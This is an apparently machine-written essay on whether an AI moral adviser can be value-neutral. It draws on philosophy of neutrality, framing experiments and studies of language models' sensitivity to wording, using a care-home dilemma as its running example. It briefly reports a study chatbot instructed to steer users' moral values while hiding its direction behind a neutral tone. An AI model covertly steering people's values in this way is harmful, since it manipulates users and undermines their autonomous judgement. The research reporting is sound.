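# Can an AI moral adviser be value-neutral?

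## What would a value-neutral AI moral adviser be?

A moral adviser is a person or system that someone consults about what they ought to do or value. Priests, doctors, older relatives and professional ethicists have long filled this role. People now also consult chatbots built on large language models (programs that learn to write from very large collections of text). An adviser is value-neutral if it favours none of a stated set of rival moral views. Many people want an AI moral adviser to be neutral, but some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that it can be, because any adviser must use some standard of value to select, word, order and weigh considerations.

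### From the ideal observer to the chatbot

An influential design for such a system predates today's chatbots. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, described software that takes moral principles from its user, gathers the relevant facts, and recommends the option that best fits those principles. In one of their modest examples, the software could help someone who cares about the environment choose the right bin for a cup by finding out what the cup is made of and where the bin's contents will go. For users who have no moral theory to enter, it would work out a set of rules from their answers to questions about particular cases. It could also come in ready-made versions, such as a Catholic one that a Catholic expert had helped to program.

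The two philosophers based their model on the "ideal observer" that Roderick Firth used in 1952 to explain what moral statements mean. On Firth's theory, calling an act right means that such an observer would react to it in a certain way, for instance with approval. The observer knows every non-moral fact and can picture them all at once. It is consistent, has no stake in the outcome and no passions to distort its view, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth gave it all the facts, not just the morally relevant ones, because deciding which facts were relevant would have assumed part of what he was trying to explain.

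A working adviser cannot consider everything, so it needs a test of what is relevant, and Giubilini and Savulescu let the user supply that test. The advice is then conditional: if these are your principles, you ought to choose this restaurant. A strict utilitarian (someone who judges acts by the total well-being they produce) would get advice based on expected utility alone, while a religious user's adviser would give expected utility less weight.

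The proposal is only partly neutral between users' moral outlooks, because Giubilini and Savulescu also wanted a panel of moral experts to install "moral filters", so that the software would never advise killing or stealing, for example. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, object that whoever sets the filters has to privilege some moral principles over others without a settled consensus to support the choice. In one of their examples, a filter against racial discrimination could block a user who wants to give preference to minority-owned businesses. Giubilini and Savulescu's partial answer is that liberal societies already enforce basic rules, such as tolerance and the protection of life, whether or not everyone accepts them. This is a fair defence of having filters, but it does not show that they are neutral.

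Unlike users of this design, people who use general chatbots rarely enter their principles before asking for advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled 1 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from distinct users. In roughly 38,000 of these, or 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Ethics was only one of nine topics, and 76% of these guidance conversations fell under health, career, relationships or money. But the classifier filed each conversation under its most prominent topic, so a moral question about a job was probably counted as a career question. The figures cover only Claude's users and rely on automated sorting.

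A much smaller survey had similar results. Of the 121 participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% asked a chatbot for advice on personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week, and 12% never did. The participants were heavy chatbot users (87% used chatbots for some purpose at least a few times a week), so the share who often ask for such advice may well be lower in the general population. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions in which some people said that talking through an ethical dilemma with a chatbot helped them step back from their first emotional reaction. Others questioned whether an AI system should have any part in shaping moral beliefs.

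Researchers have begun to build artificial moral advisers from language models. The adviser in *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* (2026), for example, combines several. Some researchers now prefer advisers that help users reflect rather than give them verdicts, as *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (2026) describes.

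*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons for wanting AI to be politically neutral that also apply to moral advice. Neutrality leaves people to make their own decisions, and it suits a world in which people reasonably disagree and cannot easily tell which view is best. Another reason is the fear that AI will steer people's choices. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, gives this fear some support. It describes chats in which the AI told users what they "should" and "must" do about careers, dating and spending, and users frequently adopted its standards as their own.

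### A question about a care home

Suppose a woman is offered a job abroad. Her father has early dementia and wants to stay in his own home, but if she leaves he will have to move into a care home. She asks a chatbot whether she should take the job.

At least three moral views bear on her question. On the duty view, a child owes care to a parent, and her father's wish to stay at home outweighs her career. On the own-life view, an adult may put her own life first as long as she makes sure her father is safe and well looked after. On the welfare view, she should do whatever leaves the people affected best off overall. All three depend on facts, such as how fast the disease is likely to progress, how good the nearby care homes are, and whether a paid carer could live with him. But two people could agree on all these facts and still disagree about what she should do. Her position resembles that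 of the young man in Jean-Paul Sartre's story who is torn between going off to fight and staying at home. Liu and colleagues compare him with the user of an artificial adviser.

### Neutral in which sense, and between what?

Political philosophers developed most of the vocabulary for this subject while debating whether a government may favour some conceptions of the good (views of what makes a human life worth living) over others. Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* (2012) sets out the main definitions, which need little change to fit an adviser.

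Neutrality of aim means not intending to promote one view over its rivals. A chatbot instructed by its makers to persuade the woman of the duty view would lack it. A calm and balanced tone is poor evidence of this kind of neutrality. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes one chatbot that was instructed to use a neutral tone, avoid taking sides, and never state the direction in which it was guiding the user.

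Neutrality of justification means acting only on reasons that do not assume one rival view is better than another. A chatbot would lack it if it left out the father's wish because its makers believed that a parent's wishes matter much less than a daughter's career. Neutrality of aim and neutrality of justification usually go together, but a chatbot can have one without the other. For example, a company might have its chatbot promote the duty view only because this pleases paying customers. The company fails on aim because it intends to promote one view, but not on justification, because it does not judge that view to be correct.

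Neutrality of effect means leaving people as likely to adopt each rival view as they were before, or helping each view equally. A chatbot that lists the woman's options alphabetically, without aiming to favour either, would still not be neutral in effect if more people chose whichever option came first.

Advice can meet one half of this last definition and fail the other. Suppose that 1,000 women face the same decision, and that before asking for advice 400 hold the duty view, 400 hold the own-life view and 200 are undecided. Afterwards, 500 hold each view. The advice has helped both views equally, but it has also made each more likely to be adopted than before. If the split were 600 to 400 instead, the advice would fail both halves.

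Any such count also needs a baseline against which to measure influence. It could be what the woman thought before she opened the chat, or what she would have concluded after talking with a friend. These may be quite different, and the second is hard to observe. Anthropic concedes that its transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts that John Rawls and Joseph Raz, two central figures in the dispute about the state, both thought this kind of neutrality unattainable.

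Calling an adviser neutral is incomplete until one specifies both the sense of "neutral" and the views it is neutral between. Patten imagines the United States staying neutral in a quarrel between Denmark and Norway to keep the friendship of Sweden, which has also stayed out of it. The United States is neutral between Denmark and Norway but partial to Sweden, so it would make little sense to ask whether it is neutral without saying between which countries.

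The chatbot, likewise, might treat the duty view and the own-life view evenly but refuse to consider the view that a man with dementia no longer matters. Whether that is a failure depends on which views the adviser is meant to be neutral between. A complete statement of an adviser's neutrality should therefore specify the sense of neutrality and the set of views it covers, and for neutrality of effect, also a baseline.

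### The argument that neutrality is impossible

With these distinctions in hand, one can set out the case against neutral advice in four steps.

1. Any piece of advice must select some considerations, put them into words, place them in some order, and stop somewhere.
2. These choices affect what people conclude.
3. Every rule for making these choices rests on values that some rival view rejects.
4. So no advice is neutral.

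Step 1 is hard to deny. A reply to the woman could mention her father's wish, the salary, the likely course of the dementia, the price of home care, a brother who lives nearby, or a promise she once made to her mother. No reply can mention everything, and whatever it does mention has to come in some order.

O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, connect this with step 2. Their example is an assistant that applies the user's own values, here those of Flora, a diner who cannot decide between roast beef, chicken, salmon and a vegan dish. Even this assistant has to present the options in some order and format, and both affect how people reason. Its designers also make many other choices that Flora could never fully trace. But step 2 is a claim about degree, and few people would care that it was true if the order of a list changed only one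 decision in ten thousand.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. Liu and colleagues offer some support for it. They point out that any mental picture of an event is simpler than the event, so people can picture the same event in several ways, and no objective standard makes one way superior. They were writing about human minds, but a chatbot's summary of a family's situation simplifies in much the same way.

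The rule "mention whatever most people consider relevant" will not satisfy someone who believes that most people undervalue duties to parents. Nor will "mention whatever the user considers relevant" satisfy someone who suspects that the user is overlooking her father. Tossing a coin to decide which option comes first is a harder case. Someone who thinks the gravest consideration should always come first will object, so step 3 still holds. But tossing a coin does not require assuming that either the duty view or the own-life view is better than the other.

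The argument also shifts between senses of neutrality. Step 2 concerns effects, so together with step 1 it counts against neutrality of effect, but only if the various influences do not cancel out. Step 3 concerns the reasons behind a choice, so it counts against neutrality of justification. The four steps do not show that a chatbot's makers must intend to promote one view over another, so they do not count against neutrality of aim.

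### Three claims that need separate treatment

People who say neutral advice is impossible may mean one of three things. The general claim is that no adviser can be neutral between all values at once. The local claim is that no adviser can be neutral even between named rival views on one question, such as the duty view and the own-life view on the care home. The stance claim is that choosing to be neutral is itself taking a contestable moral position.

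The local claim entails the general claim, but the general claim does not entail the local one. Advice that is neutral between all values is also neutral between any smaller set of named views, so if neutrality is impossible for the smaller set, it is impossible for all values. But neutrality between all values may fail because of a view outside the smaller set, just as someone can favour Sweden and still be neutral between Denmark and Norway. In the care-home case, the person who objects to the coin toss may hold neither the duty view nor the own-life view. Step 3 refers only to "some rival view", so it supports only the general claim.

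Published arguments that neutrality is impossible do not always distinguish these claims. Fisher and colleagues argue that taking a position is unavoidable on every political topic, which is the local claim applied to each topic. One of their reasons is that the political spectrum has no neutral point, since the moderate views between left and right are themselves a political position. This shows that an adviser who recommends the middle course is not neutral between left, right and centre, but the adviser may still be neutral between left and right. Another of their reasons is that the idea of neutrality itself affirms particular values, such as tolerance and civility. This is the stance claim, and it could be true even where the local claim is false, as in Patten's example, where the United States stays out of the quarrel for a reason that is not itself neutral.

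For most people who consult a chatbot, the local claim is the one that matters in practice. The woman may reasonably want an adviser that does not tilt her towards the care home or away from it, and such an adviser need not be neutral between all the values anyone has ever held. A critic who says she cannot have this would have to show that every way of writing the reply leans to one side. Experiments can partly test whether replies lean in their effects, by giving people the same facts in different words and counting how many change their answer.

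## Does the wording of advice favour one answer?

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia chose between two programmes against an imaginary disease likely to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of these, 72% chose the first programme. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme, although saving 200 of the 600 people is the same as letting 400 die.

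Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life gained or lost counts for a little less than the one before. The word "saved" sets the reference point at 600 deaths, so saving 200 people for certain seems better than a one-in-three chance of saving 600. The word "die" sets it at no deaths, so 400 certain deaths seem worse than a two-in-three chance of 600.

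### Equivalent words and different emphasis

Two descriptions are logically equivalent if no possible situation would make one true and the other false. Equivalence framing means switching between such descriptions, as in the epidemic problem. Emphasis framing means stressing different facts about the same situation.

A chatbot advising the woman with the job offer could do either. Suppose that 90% of residents of the nearby care home settle within three months. Telling her this is equivalent to telling her that 10% do not. But the chatbot could also accurately say either that taking the job would mean keeping her father safe, with staff on hand day and night, or that it would mean overriding his wish to stay in his own home.

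The two descriptions differ in meaning, because if her father came round to the idea of moving, "keeping him safe" would still be true but "overriding his wish" would not. "Keeping him safe" also favours the own-life view, while "overriding his wish" favours the duty view.

The epidemic experiment is evidence only about equivalence framing. Emphasis framing gives people different reasons, so a change in their answers is less surprising and harder to call a mistake.

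### Philosophers are affected too

Training in moral reasoning may not protect people from these effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their judgements about as much as it affected other people's.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, repeated the test on a larger scale, with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated actions from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). One action was diverting a runaway boxcar so that it killed one person instead of five. People who judged this case first gave it an average of 3.2, on the good side of the scale. People who had just judged a case in which someone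 pushes or drops a person into the boxcar's path gave it an average of 4.2, slightly on the bad side. The order of the cases affected the philosophers no less than the others.

The same participants answered versions of the epidemic problem. Among the philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options described how many people would die, compared with 32% when the options described how many would be saved. Among the other participants, 83% and 43% did. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who already knew about framing effects, or who said they had held stable opinions on the subject before the experiment.

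There is weaker evidence that order affects people's general principles. In the 2012 study, the order of the cases also changed the share of philosophers who endorsed the doctrine of double effect (here, the principle that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing them as a side effect) by 16 percentage points. In the 2015 study there was almost no difference, at 59% against 62%. If this holds more widely, the wording of a reply could change what the woman decides about her father without changing her general view of duties to parents. A test of neutrality of effect should therefore measure people's decisions as well as the moral views they profess.

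### What the argument from wording shows

These experiments support a more specific version of the argument against neutral advice. Advice has to be worded somehow, and equivalent wordings lead people to different answers, so any wording has some influence.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises justify. If two wordings lead people to different answers, at most one can leave them with the answer they would have given anyway, but one of them still might. The experiments also don't show that every choice of words matters. For example, few people would change their minds about the care home because a chatbot wrote "begin" instead of "start".

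Tversky and Kahneman found a gap of 50 percentage points between two wordings, but they could not compare either group with people who had read no wording, because nobody can choose between programmes without some description of them. It is therefore unclear whether "saved" made people too cautious or "die" made them too willing to gamble. For the same reason, it is hard to tell whether advice has influenced people. It is easier to test whether two wordings have different effects, and whether a third would narrow the gap.

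### Three remedies

One remedy is to give both wordings. The chatbot could write that 90% of residents settle and 10% do not. Bermúdez (2022) writes in *Against extensionality* that presenting both descriptions at once reduces the classic framing effects, citing a 1999 experiment by Bernstein, Chapman and Elstein.

It is less clear that showing people the two wordings one after the other removes the bias. In the 2015 experiment, each participant answered two similar problems, one worded in terms of lives saved and the other in terms of deaths. Their answers to the problem they saw second were closer to an even split. Seeing both wordings may have partly corrected the bias. But some people may have repeated their first choice to be consistent, in which case the first wording still influenced their second answer.

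With emphasis framing, an adviser can give both descriptions by writing that the move would keep the woman's father safe and would override his wish. She then sees both points. But one still comes before the other, "override" still sounds harsher than "go against", and someone still had to choose which considerations to include in the reply.

Another remedy is to randomise the order, but the influences cancel out across many users only if putting safety first helps one answer exactly as much as putting the father's wish first helps the other. Order effects are often lopsided. *Order effects in moral judgment (2012)* argues that order changes people's judgement of an action only when they normally find it acceptable and a case they find unacceptable comes immediately before it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 results were less absolute but also uneven. The rating for diverting the boxcar moved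 by a full point, while the rating for pushing someone in front of it moved only from 5.5 to 5.2. Randomising the order of the cases spread its influence evenly among the participants but did not cancel it, since the average rating for diverting the boxcar was 3.7, half a point harsher than the rating from people who judged it first.

The adviser could also warn the user. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested something similar. They told half of their participants to consider how they might respond to "different ways of describing the case" and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took roughly twice as long, but the effects of framing and order did not shrink. That instruction was general, and a chatbot could give a more specific warning, such as "I have described this as a matter of safety, and you might feel differently if I had begun with your father's wish." This would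 probably work better, but mainly because it also gives the user the other description.

### Does unintended influence favour a side?

Suppose the chatbot tosses a coin to decide what to mention first, the coin picks safety, and this order sways the woman towards taking the job. The coin toss doesn't violate neutrality of aim or neutrality of justification, so whether the reply favoured a side depends on how one understands neutrality of effect.

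Putting the options in random order can influence a woman's decision about her father without being partial to either option. Similarly, a referee's coin toss before a football match may give one team the wind at its back, but nobody accuses the referee of favouring that team. One could object that the order did favour one answer in her case, since she is making only one decision and it is no comfort to her that another user got the opposite order. She can fairly complain that an important decision depended on something irrelevant. But she would have had the same complaint if the coin had landed the other way, so her complaint is about how fragile her decision was, not about partiality.

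Influence that always runs in the same direction is different, even if nobody intended it. A language model may learn to mention safety first in every similar conversation. If this made people 5 percentage points more likely to move a parent into a care home, it would produce 500 extra moves among 10,000 people in the woman's position. Such an adviser seems to favour one answer. But a model's makers can measure whether it has this tendency and try to correct it. The argument from wording gives them a reason to check every reply for a lean, but it does not establish the local claim.

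### When the user's wording changes the model's answer

Language models are themselves sensitive to wording. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, put 14 dilemmas to 16 models. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The model had to agree or disagree with one of two statements, either that he should rob the store or that he should not. A model with a settled view would normally accept one statement and reject the other. Each model answered each version 30 times, and the audit also included two longer wordings that mentioned the goal of saving the daughter.

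Four small models, which anyone can download and run, answered inconsistently. Across all the dilemmas, they agreed that the person should do the act 24% of the time, but rejected the claim that the person should not do it 77% of the time. They therefore disagreed with about three-quarters of the statements, whether these were for or against the act. The eight American commercial models were more consistent on average, at 25% and 34% on the same two measures, and the four Chinese models were at 37% and 21%. Averages can hide large inconsistencies in single cases, however. In the robbery case, the American models agreed that the repairman should rob the store 40% of the time and rejected the statement that he should not 98% of the time. The commercial models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced.

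Scoring models only on whether they agree or disagree exaggerates the effect of wording. Someone who thinks an act is permissible but not required could reject both the "should" and the "should not" statement without contradiction, although human coders found only one such response in a sample of 198. More often, the verdict misrepresented the model's reasoning. The two contradicted each other in 13% of the sample, and of 102 responses scored as endorsing the act, a human reader found that 39 did not. By the human coders' count, 34% of responses supported the act with "should" in the statement and 26% with "should not". The wording does affect the answers, but much less than the small models' raw scores suggest. The models also had to give a verdict before their reasons, which a chatbot in ordinary use need not do. Wording changed the answers of Grok 4.1 less than half as much in the version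 that reasons before answering as in the version that does not.

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (May 2026) tested changes of emphasis by rewording two-option dilemmas in three ways. Value-tinted versions retold the situation in language that emphasised one value. Temporal versions described one option by its short-term consequences and the other by its long-term ones. Vivid versions made one option more concrete. The researchers then counted how often three small open models switched to the other option, and compared this with how often the models switched after a plain paraphrase.

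| Change of wording | Answers that switched | Switched after a plain paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted | 36–47% | 18–22% |
| Temporal | 23–38% | 16–23% |
| Vivid | 9–17% | 11–19% |

Vividness therefore made no more difference on average than a paraphrase did. Value-tinted wording made a large difference, including in dilemmas close to the care-home case, where a person's obligations to work, family or friends conflict. In those dilemmas, the models switched 35% to 55% of the time, compared with 17% to 29% after a paraphrase. But the value-tinted and temporal versions deliberately pushed the model towards the option it had not chosen, while the paraphrases did not. The figures show how far someone can push these models, which is probably further than users push them by accident.

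Hwang and colleagues also tried telling the models to judge objectively, but the models then switched more often, in slightly more than half of all cases. A technique that altered the models' internal processing to hold them closer to their own stated values cut the overall switching rate to between 13% and 21%. This made the models more consistent but not more neutral, since an adviser that always applied the duty view would also be perfectly consistent.

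Both studies show that the user's wording can change the model's answer, but the argument about advice depends on whether the model's wording affects what the user decides, which neither study measured. A direct test would give two groups of people the same advice in different words and compare their decisions. The experiments with students and philosophers are similar to this test, because participants read short texts, much as chatbot users do. But the problems were hypothetical, and participants could not ask questions. The chatbot mentioned earlier that guided users' moral views while keeping a neutral tone is closer to real chatbot use, but it had been instructed to steer them and had a whole conversation to do so.

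The two directions of influence could also reinforce each other. A woman who asks whether it would be wrong to put her father in a home may get a more discouraging answer than one who asks whether it would be all right to take the job. The first woman might then take the reply as independent support for a worry her question already expressed.

### When do two descriptions state the same facts?

Experiments on framing require researchers to judge that two descriptions state the same facts, and others can sometimes dispute that judgement. In one of the value-tinted examples from Hwang and colleagues, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes either "a post unsafe for people" or "a contested idea raising an open debate". Someone who thinks the ideology is harmful would say the last version leaves out the most important fact about it.

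The psychologist David Mandel has raised this kind of objection even to the epidemic problem. He argues that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". If so, the descriptions are not equivalent, and it could be reasonable to choose differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording would then have affected people's answers to the second problem they saw as strongly as their answers to the first, and it did not.

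Bermúdez goes further and argues that it can be rational to value an outcome differently under two descriptions, even when one knows that both describe the same outcome. His example is Agamemnon, the Greek king who must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia before his fleet can sail. Agamemnon prefers following the goddess Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, but he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. Yet he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

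Decision theorists usually hold that a change of description should never change a preference. If only the act itself counts, Agamemnon seems to prefer the sacrifice to the alternative and also the alternative to the sacrifice. Bermúdez replies that people always choose between outcomes under some description, and that different descriptions make different reasons visible. To take account of all the reasons in a complicated situation, a person has to consider it under several descriptions, and may rationally respond differently to each. He does not defend the answers people give to the epidemic problem, where they usually fail to notice that the options are the same and withdraw their answers when someone points it out.

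A critic could accept most of this and still reject the conclusion. Agamemnon has one reason for the sacrifice and another against it, and a full description of the act would include both. He could then form a single preference about the act under that description, however painful it was. This seems a plausible account of what he should do in the end, and Bermúdez's argument does not clearly rule it out. But it depends on someone judging when the description is full enough.

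The same difficulty arises in the care-home case. "90% settle" and "10% do not settle" are logically equivalent, but logic cannot establish that "keeping him safe" adequately describes the move. On the duty view it does not, because it leaves out the father's wish. Someone who holds the welfare view might find it adequate if the father would soon be content in his new home. A chatbot that treats "keeping him safe" as interchangeable with a description that includes his wish has already taken a position on how much that wish matters.

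## Who decides which considerations are morally relevant?

An adviser has to choose a consideration before describing it. Any situation has indefinitely many true descriptions. The woman's father has dementia, but he also has grey hair, a garden he still looks after, and a neighbour who plays chess with him on Thursdays. By the time the woman weighs her father's wish against her career, something has already narrowed the situation to a few features. A feature the advice leaves out will play no part in her decision unless she thinks of it herself.

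### Five considerations out of twelve

Suppose twelve considerations bear on her choice: her father's wish to stay at home, the likely course of his dementia, the quality of nearby care homes, the price of care at home, a brother who lives nearby, her promise to her mother, the salary, the job's effect on her career, how worn out she is from caring for him, how often she could fly back, whether the employer would hold the job open, and what her father gave up to raise her.

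If a readable reply has room for five of these twelve considerations, there are 12! / (5! × 7!) = 792 possible selections, and 462 of them leave out the father's wish. Each selection has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, which makes 792 × 120 = 95,040 possible ordered lists.

These numbers show how much choice there is, but not that any particular list is biased. If six of the twelve considerations favour taking the job and six favour staying, no list of five can be balanced by having equal numbers on each side, and 192 of the 792 possible lists split four to one or five to nothing. A list of six could have three on each side, but counting considerations this way gives a promise to her mother the same weight as the price of a carer.

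Leaving out a single fact can also reverse a verdict. Vaccarino Bremner (2022), in *Practical judgment as reflective judgment*, repeats an example from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy. Causing someone pain is wrong, but not if the pain is a lawful punishment for an offence, unless the court convicted an innocent person. The verdict depends on where one stops adding facts. The woman may have promised her mother never to put her father in a home, and her mother may later have released her from the promise. A chatbot that mentioned only the promise would push her towards staying.

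### How people learn what to notice

Salience is how much a feature draws attention. Moral relevance is its bearing on what ought to be done, whether or not anyone notices it. If the woman's father shouted at a nurse last week, she may talk mostly about that, although it has little bearing on where he should live. She may never mention his Thursday chess game, which he would have to give up if he moved.

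Under Immanuel Kant's main test of an action, the categorical imperative, a person must be able to will that everyone act on the same principle. Elizabeth Anscombe objected that the result depends on how the person describes the action, and that every action has innumerable descriptions. In her example, a man who poisons a group of Nazis through their water supply is also moving his arm, operating a pump and replenishing the water supply. "Moving my arm" passes Kant's test easily, while "poisoning the inhabitants" does not.

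Barbara Herman, a philosopher in Kant's tradition, replied that people bring "rules of moral salience" to the test. As Vaccarino Bremner explains, people learn these rules through upbringing and moral training, and use them to judge which features of a situation they should consider. The rules are not themselves moral rules, and people with a different upbringing may learn different ones. In *Moral Literacy* (1997), Herman compares moral competence with the ability to read and write. She argues that nearly everyone can acquire it, but that people can exercise it only in a local idiom, and that it need not be culturally neutral. She adds that some of the values people grow up with come from unjust institutions.

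If Herman is right about people, a language model that learned from human writing has probably also picked up local habits of noticing some considerations and not others. But a habit with a local origin need not favor either of two particular views. Someone brought up to take promises seriously will notice the woman's promise to her mother whether or not he thinks she should take the job.

Onora O'Neill, another Kantian, gives noticing a smaller role, as a preliminary to moral decision. She reasons that a person who has noticed bullying still has to decide whether to step in. Vaccarino Bremner replies that judging a scene to be bullying rather than teasing already suggests that one should step in. She also holds that newly noticed features can lead people to revise their principles. An adviser that drew the woman's attention to something new might then change both her decision about the job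 and her view of what daughters owe their parents.

The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch went further in *The Idea of Perfection*, an essay in The Yale Review. She argued that much of moral life lies in how people see things, and opposed the view that goodness is a label people attach to the world by choosing. In her best-known example, a woman who thinks her daughter-in-law undignified and juvenile makes an effort to look again, and comes to see her as spontaneous and youthful, though the daughter-in-law has not changed. Murdoch called this effort attention, an idea she took from the French philosopher Simone Weil. *Murdoch on Ethical Formation in a Changing World* describes it as a kind of waiting, in which we let other people come forth without pressing our own will on them.

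On Murdoch's account, we can't first gather the facts neutrally and then begin the moral work, because seeing someone fairly is already moral work. A critic could say that the mother-in-law learned no new fact and simply became kinder. Murdoch thought her kinder view was also more accurate, but that is much harder to establish than the change in her attitude. Either way, a chatbot is badly placed to attend to the woman's father, since it usually has only her account of him. It could ask her what he enjoys about living at home, but in choosing what to ask, it would also be selecting which considerations are relevant.

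### Can language models pick out what matters?

Most tests of moral reasoning in language models use stories whose writers have already selected the morally relevant details. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, call this "pre-highlighting". The writers usually keep only details with an obvious moral point, use loaded words such as "steal" or "save", and end with an explicit dilemma. Because they leave out details such as the weather and the furniture, readers assume that whatever remains matters. A model could do well on such stories and still miss the important features of a messier account, such as the ones people type into chatbots.

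Kilov and colleagues divided moral competence into five abilities: identifying relevant features, weighing them, giving reasons for them, combining the reasons into a conclusion, and recognising what further information is needed. They ran two experiments with 12 stories each, comparing six models with non-philosophers. For each story, the researchers used the best of several human answers. Other members of the public (590 in the first experiment and 586 in the second) chose the better of two answers on each ability.

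The first experiment used published stories, and the second used new ones with less loaded language and plenty of irrelevant detail. In one of the new stories, a man called Nguyen must decide whether to honor his grandmother's request to have her life support switched off. The story also mentions her blue hair, the cold day and the white walls of the hospital room. The table lists the models whose answers were significantly better or worse than humans'.

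| Ability | Published stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant features | Better: GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Worse: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 |
| Weighing them | Better: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Worse: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| Giving reasons | Better: GPT-4o | No difference |
| Reaching a conclusion | Better: Llama 3.3 | No difference |
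| Recognising missing information | Better: DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Better: Gemini 1.5 Flash |

The reversal in the first row is clear but moderate. Based on the researchers' scores, judges would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list of features to the human one about 53% of the time for the published stories and 41% of the time for the new ones. For GPT-4o, the figure was 58% for the published stories and not significantly different from 50% for the new ones.

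Irrelevant detail may not explain the whole change. The models may have seen the published stories in training, and most judges lived in North America in the first experiment but in Britain in the second. GPT-4o also helped rewrite the new stories, which may have given it an advantage. Newer models have since replaced all six, so the results may not hold for current chatbots.

The scoring method also limits what the study can show about neutrality. The judges chose the list they thought better, and by this measure professional philosophers did no better than anyone else. A high score therefore shows that a model's selection agrees with public opinion, which may favour one moral view.

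Researchers who want to know whether a model ignores irrelevant details must first decide which details are irrelevant. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (February 2026), Shaw, Hahn and colleagues assembled 30 short texts and 30 images with pleasant, neutral or unpleasant content, such as a picnic, a wall or a foul smell. They placed these before moral questions and measured how the answers changed. In dilemmas with a clearly preferable option, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant texts made one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, over 30% less likely on average to choose the action that followed a moral rule.

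That figure is the extreme case. Pleasant and neutral texts also made Llama-3.2-3B less likely to follow the rules, so the unpleasantness was only part of the cause. GPT-4.1, the one large commercial model in the study, showed no significant change on two of the three sets of questions. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help. Letting them reason before answering reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

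When building their collection, Shaw and colleagues removed texts about events such as a death in the family, because grief might excuse someone from their usual duties. This is sensible, but it is still a moral judgement, and they concede that moral irrelevance is "highly subjective and contextual". One of the new stories from Kilov and colleagues raises the same difficulty. Chloe must decide whether to tell a friend that the friend's boyfriend has slept with someone else. She can hear cars outside her window, and she follows the teachings of her local church. Almost anyone would consider the cars irrelevant, but religious and secular readers may well disagree about whether the church's teachings are relevant.

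### Who counts at all?

Some disputes about relevance concern whose interests matter. In another of the new stories, Julian's grandmother serves him grilled octopus at her 80th birthday dinner, a week after he has read a book about how intelligent octopuses are. If an adviser lists only his grandmother's feelings, his family's expectations and his own discomfort, it treats the octopus's interests as irrelevant without saying so. Someone who thinks animal suffering matters would say the list leaves out the main reason to refuse the dish.

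Pregnancy raises the same problem with higher stakes. In one of the published stories, Esther wants to continue her pregnancy, but her partner John wants her to have an abortion because they have little money. The story ends with the question of whether she should give in to the financial pressure or keep the baby despite the hardship. Someone who believes a fetus has a right to life would say the most important consideration is missing, while someone who believes it has no such right would object to a list that included "the rights of the unborn child" as though everyone accepted them. The adviser could say that people disagree about whether a fetus counts morally. That would make the dispute explicit, but people on both sides may think the answer is too clear to present as an open question.

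Moral advice can leave out people who are not yet alive. A chatbot helping someone decide whether to work at a coal mine might mention the pay, the danger and the jobs the mine brings to the town. Whether it should also mention people who will live with a warmer climate in 2150 depends on how much their interests matter, which is disputed.

### Including whatever any reasonable view counts as relevant

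An adviser could avoid these disputes by mentioning every consideration that is relevant on any reasonable view. It could then include the octopus on Julian's list without claiming that octopuses matter. But it would need a test for which views are reasonable. A test of popularity would have excluded many objections to slavery for much of history. A test of logical consistency would admit the view that a man with dementia no longer matters, since a person can hold it without contradicting himself. A test of moral decency would exclude that view, but only by relying on a moral standard that its supporters reject.

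The rule also needs a limit on how many considerations to include. If three views each have two top-ranked considerations, and none overlap, there are six, one too many for a reply with room for five.

*MoReBench* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, tests language models on 1,000 moral dilemmas. The researchers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning, at least 20 for each dilemma. Each criterion carries a weight from −3 to +3, and 39% of the criteria concern identifying what is relevant. The experts thus decided in advance what a good answer must mention.

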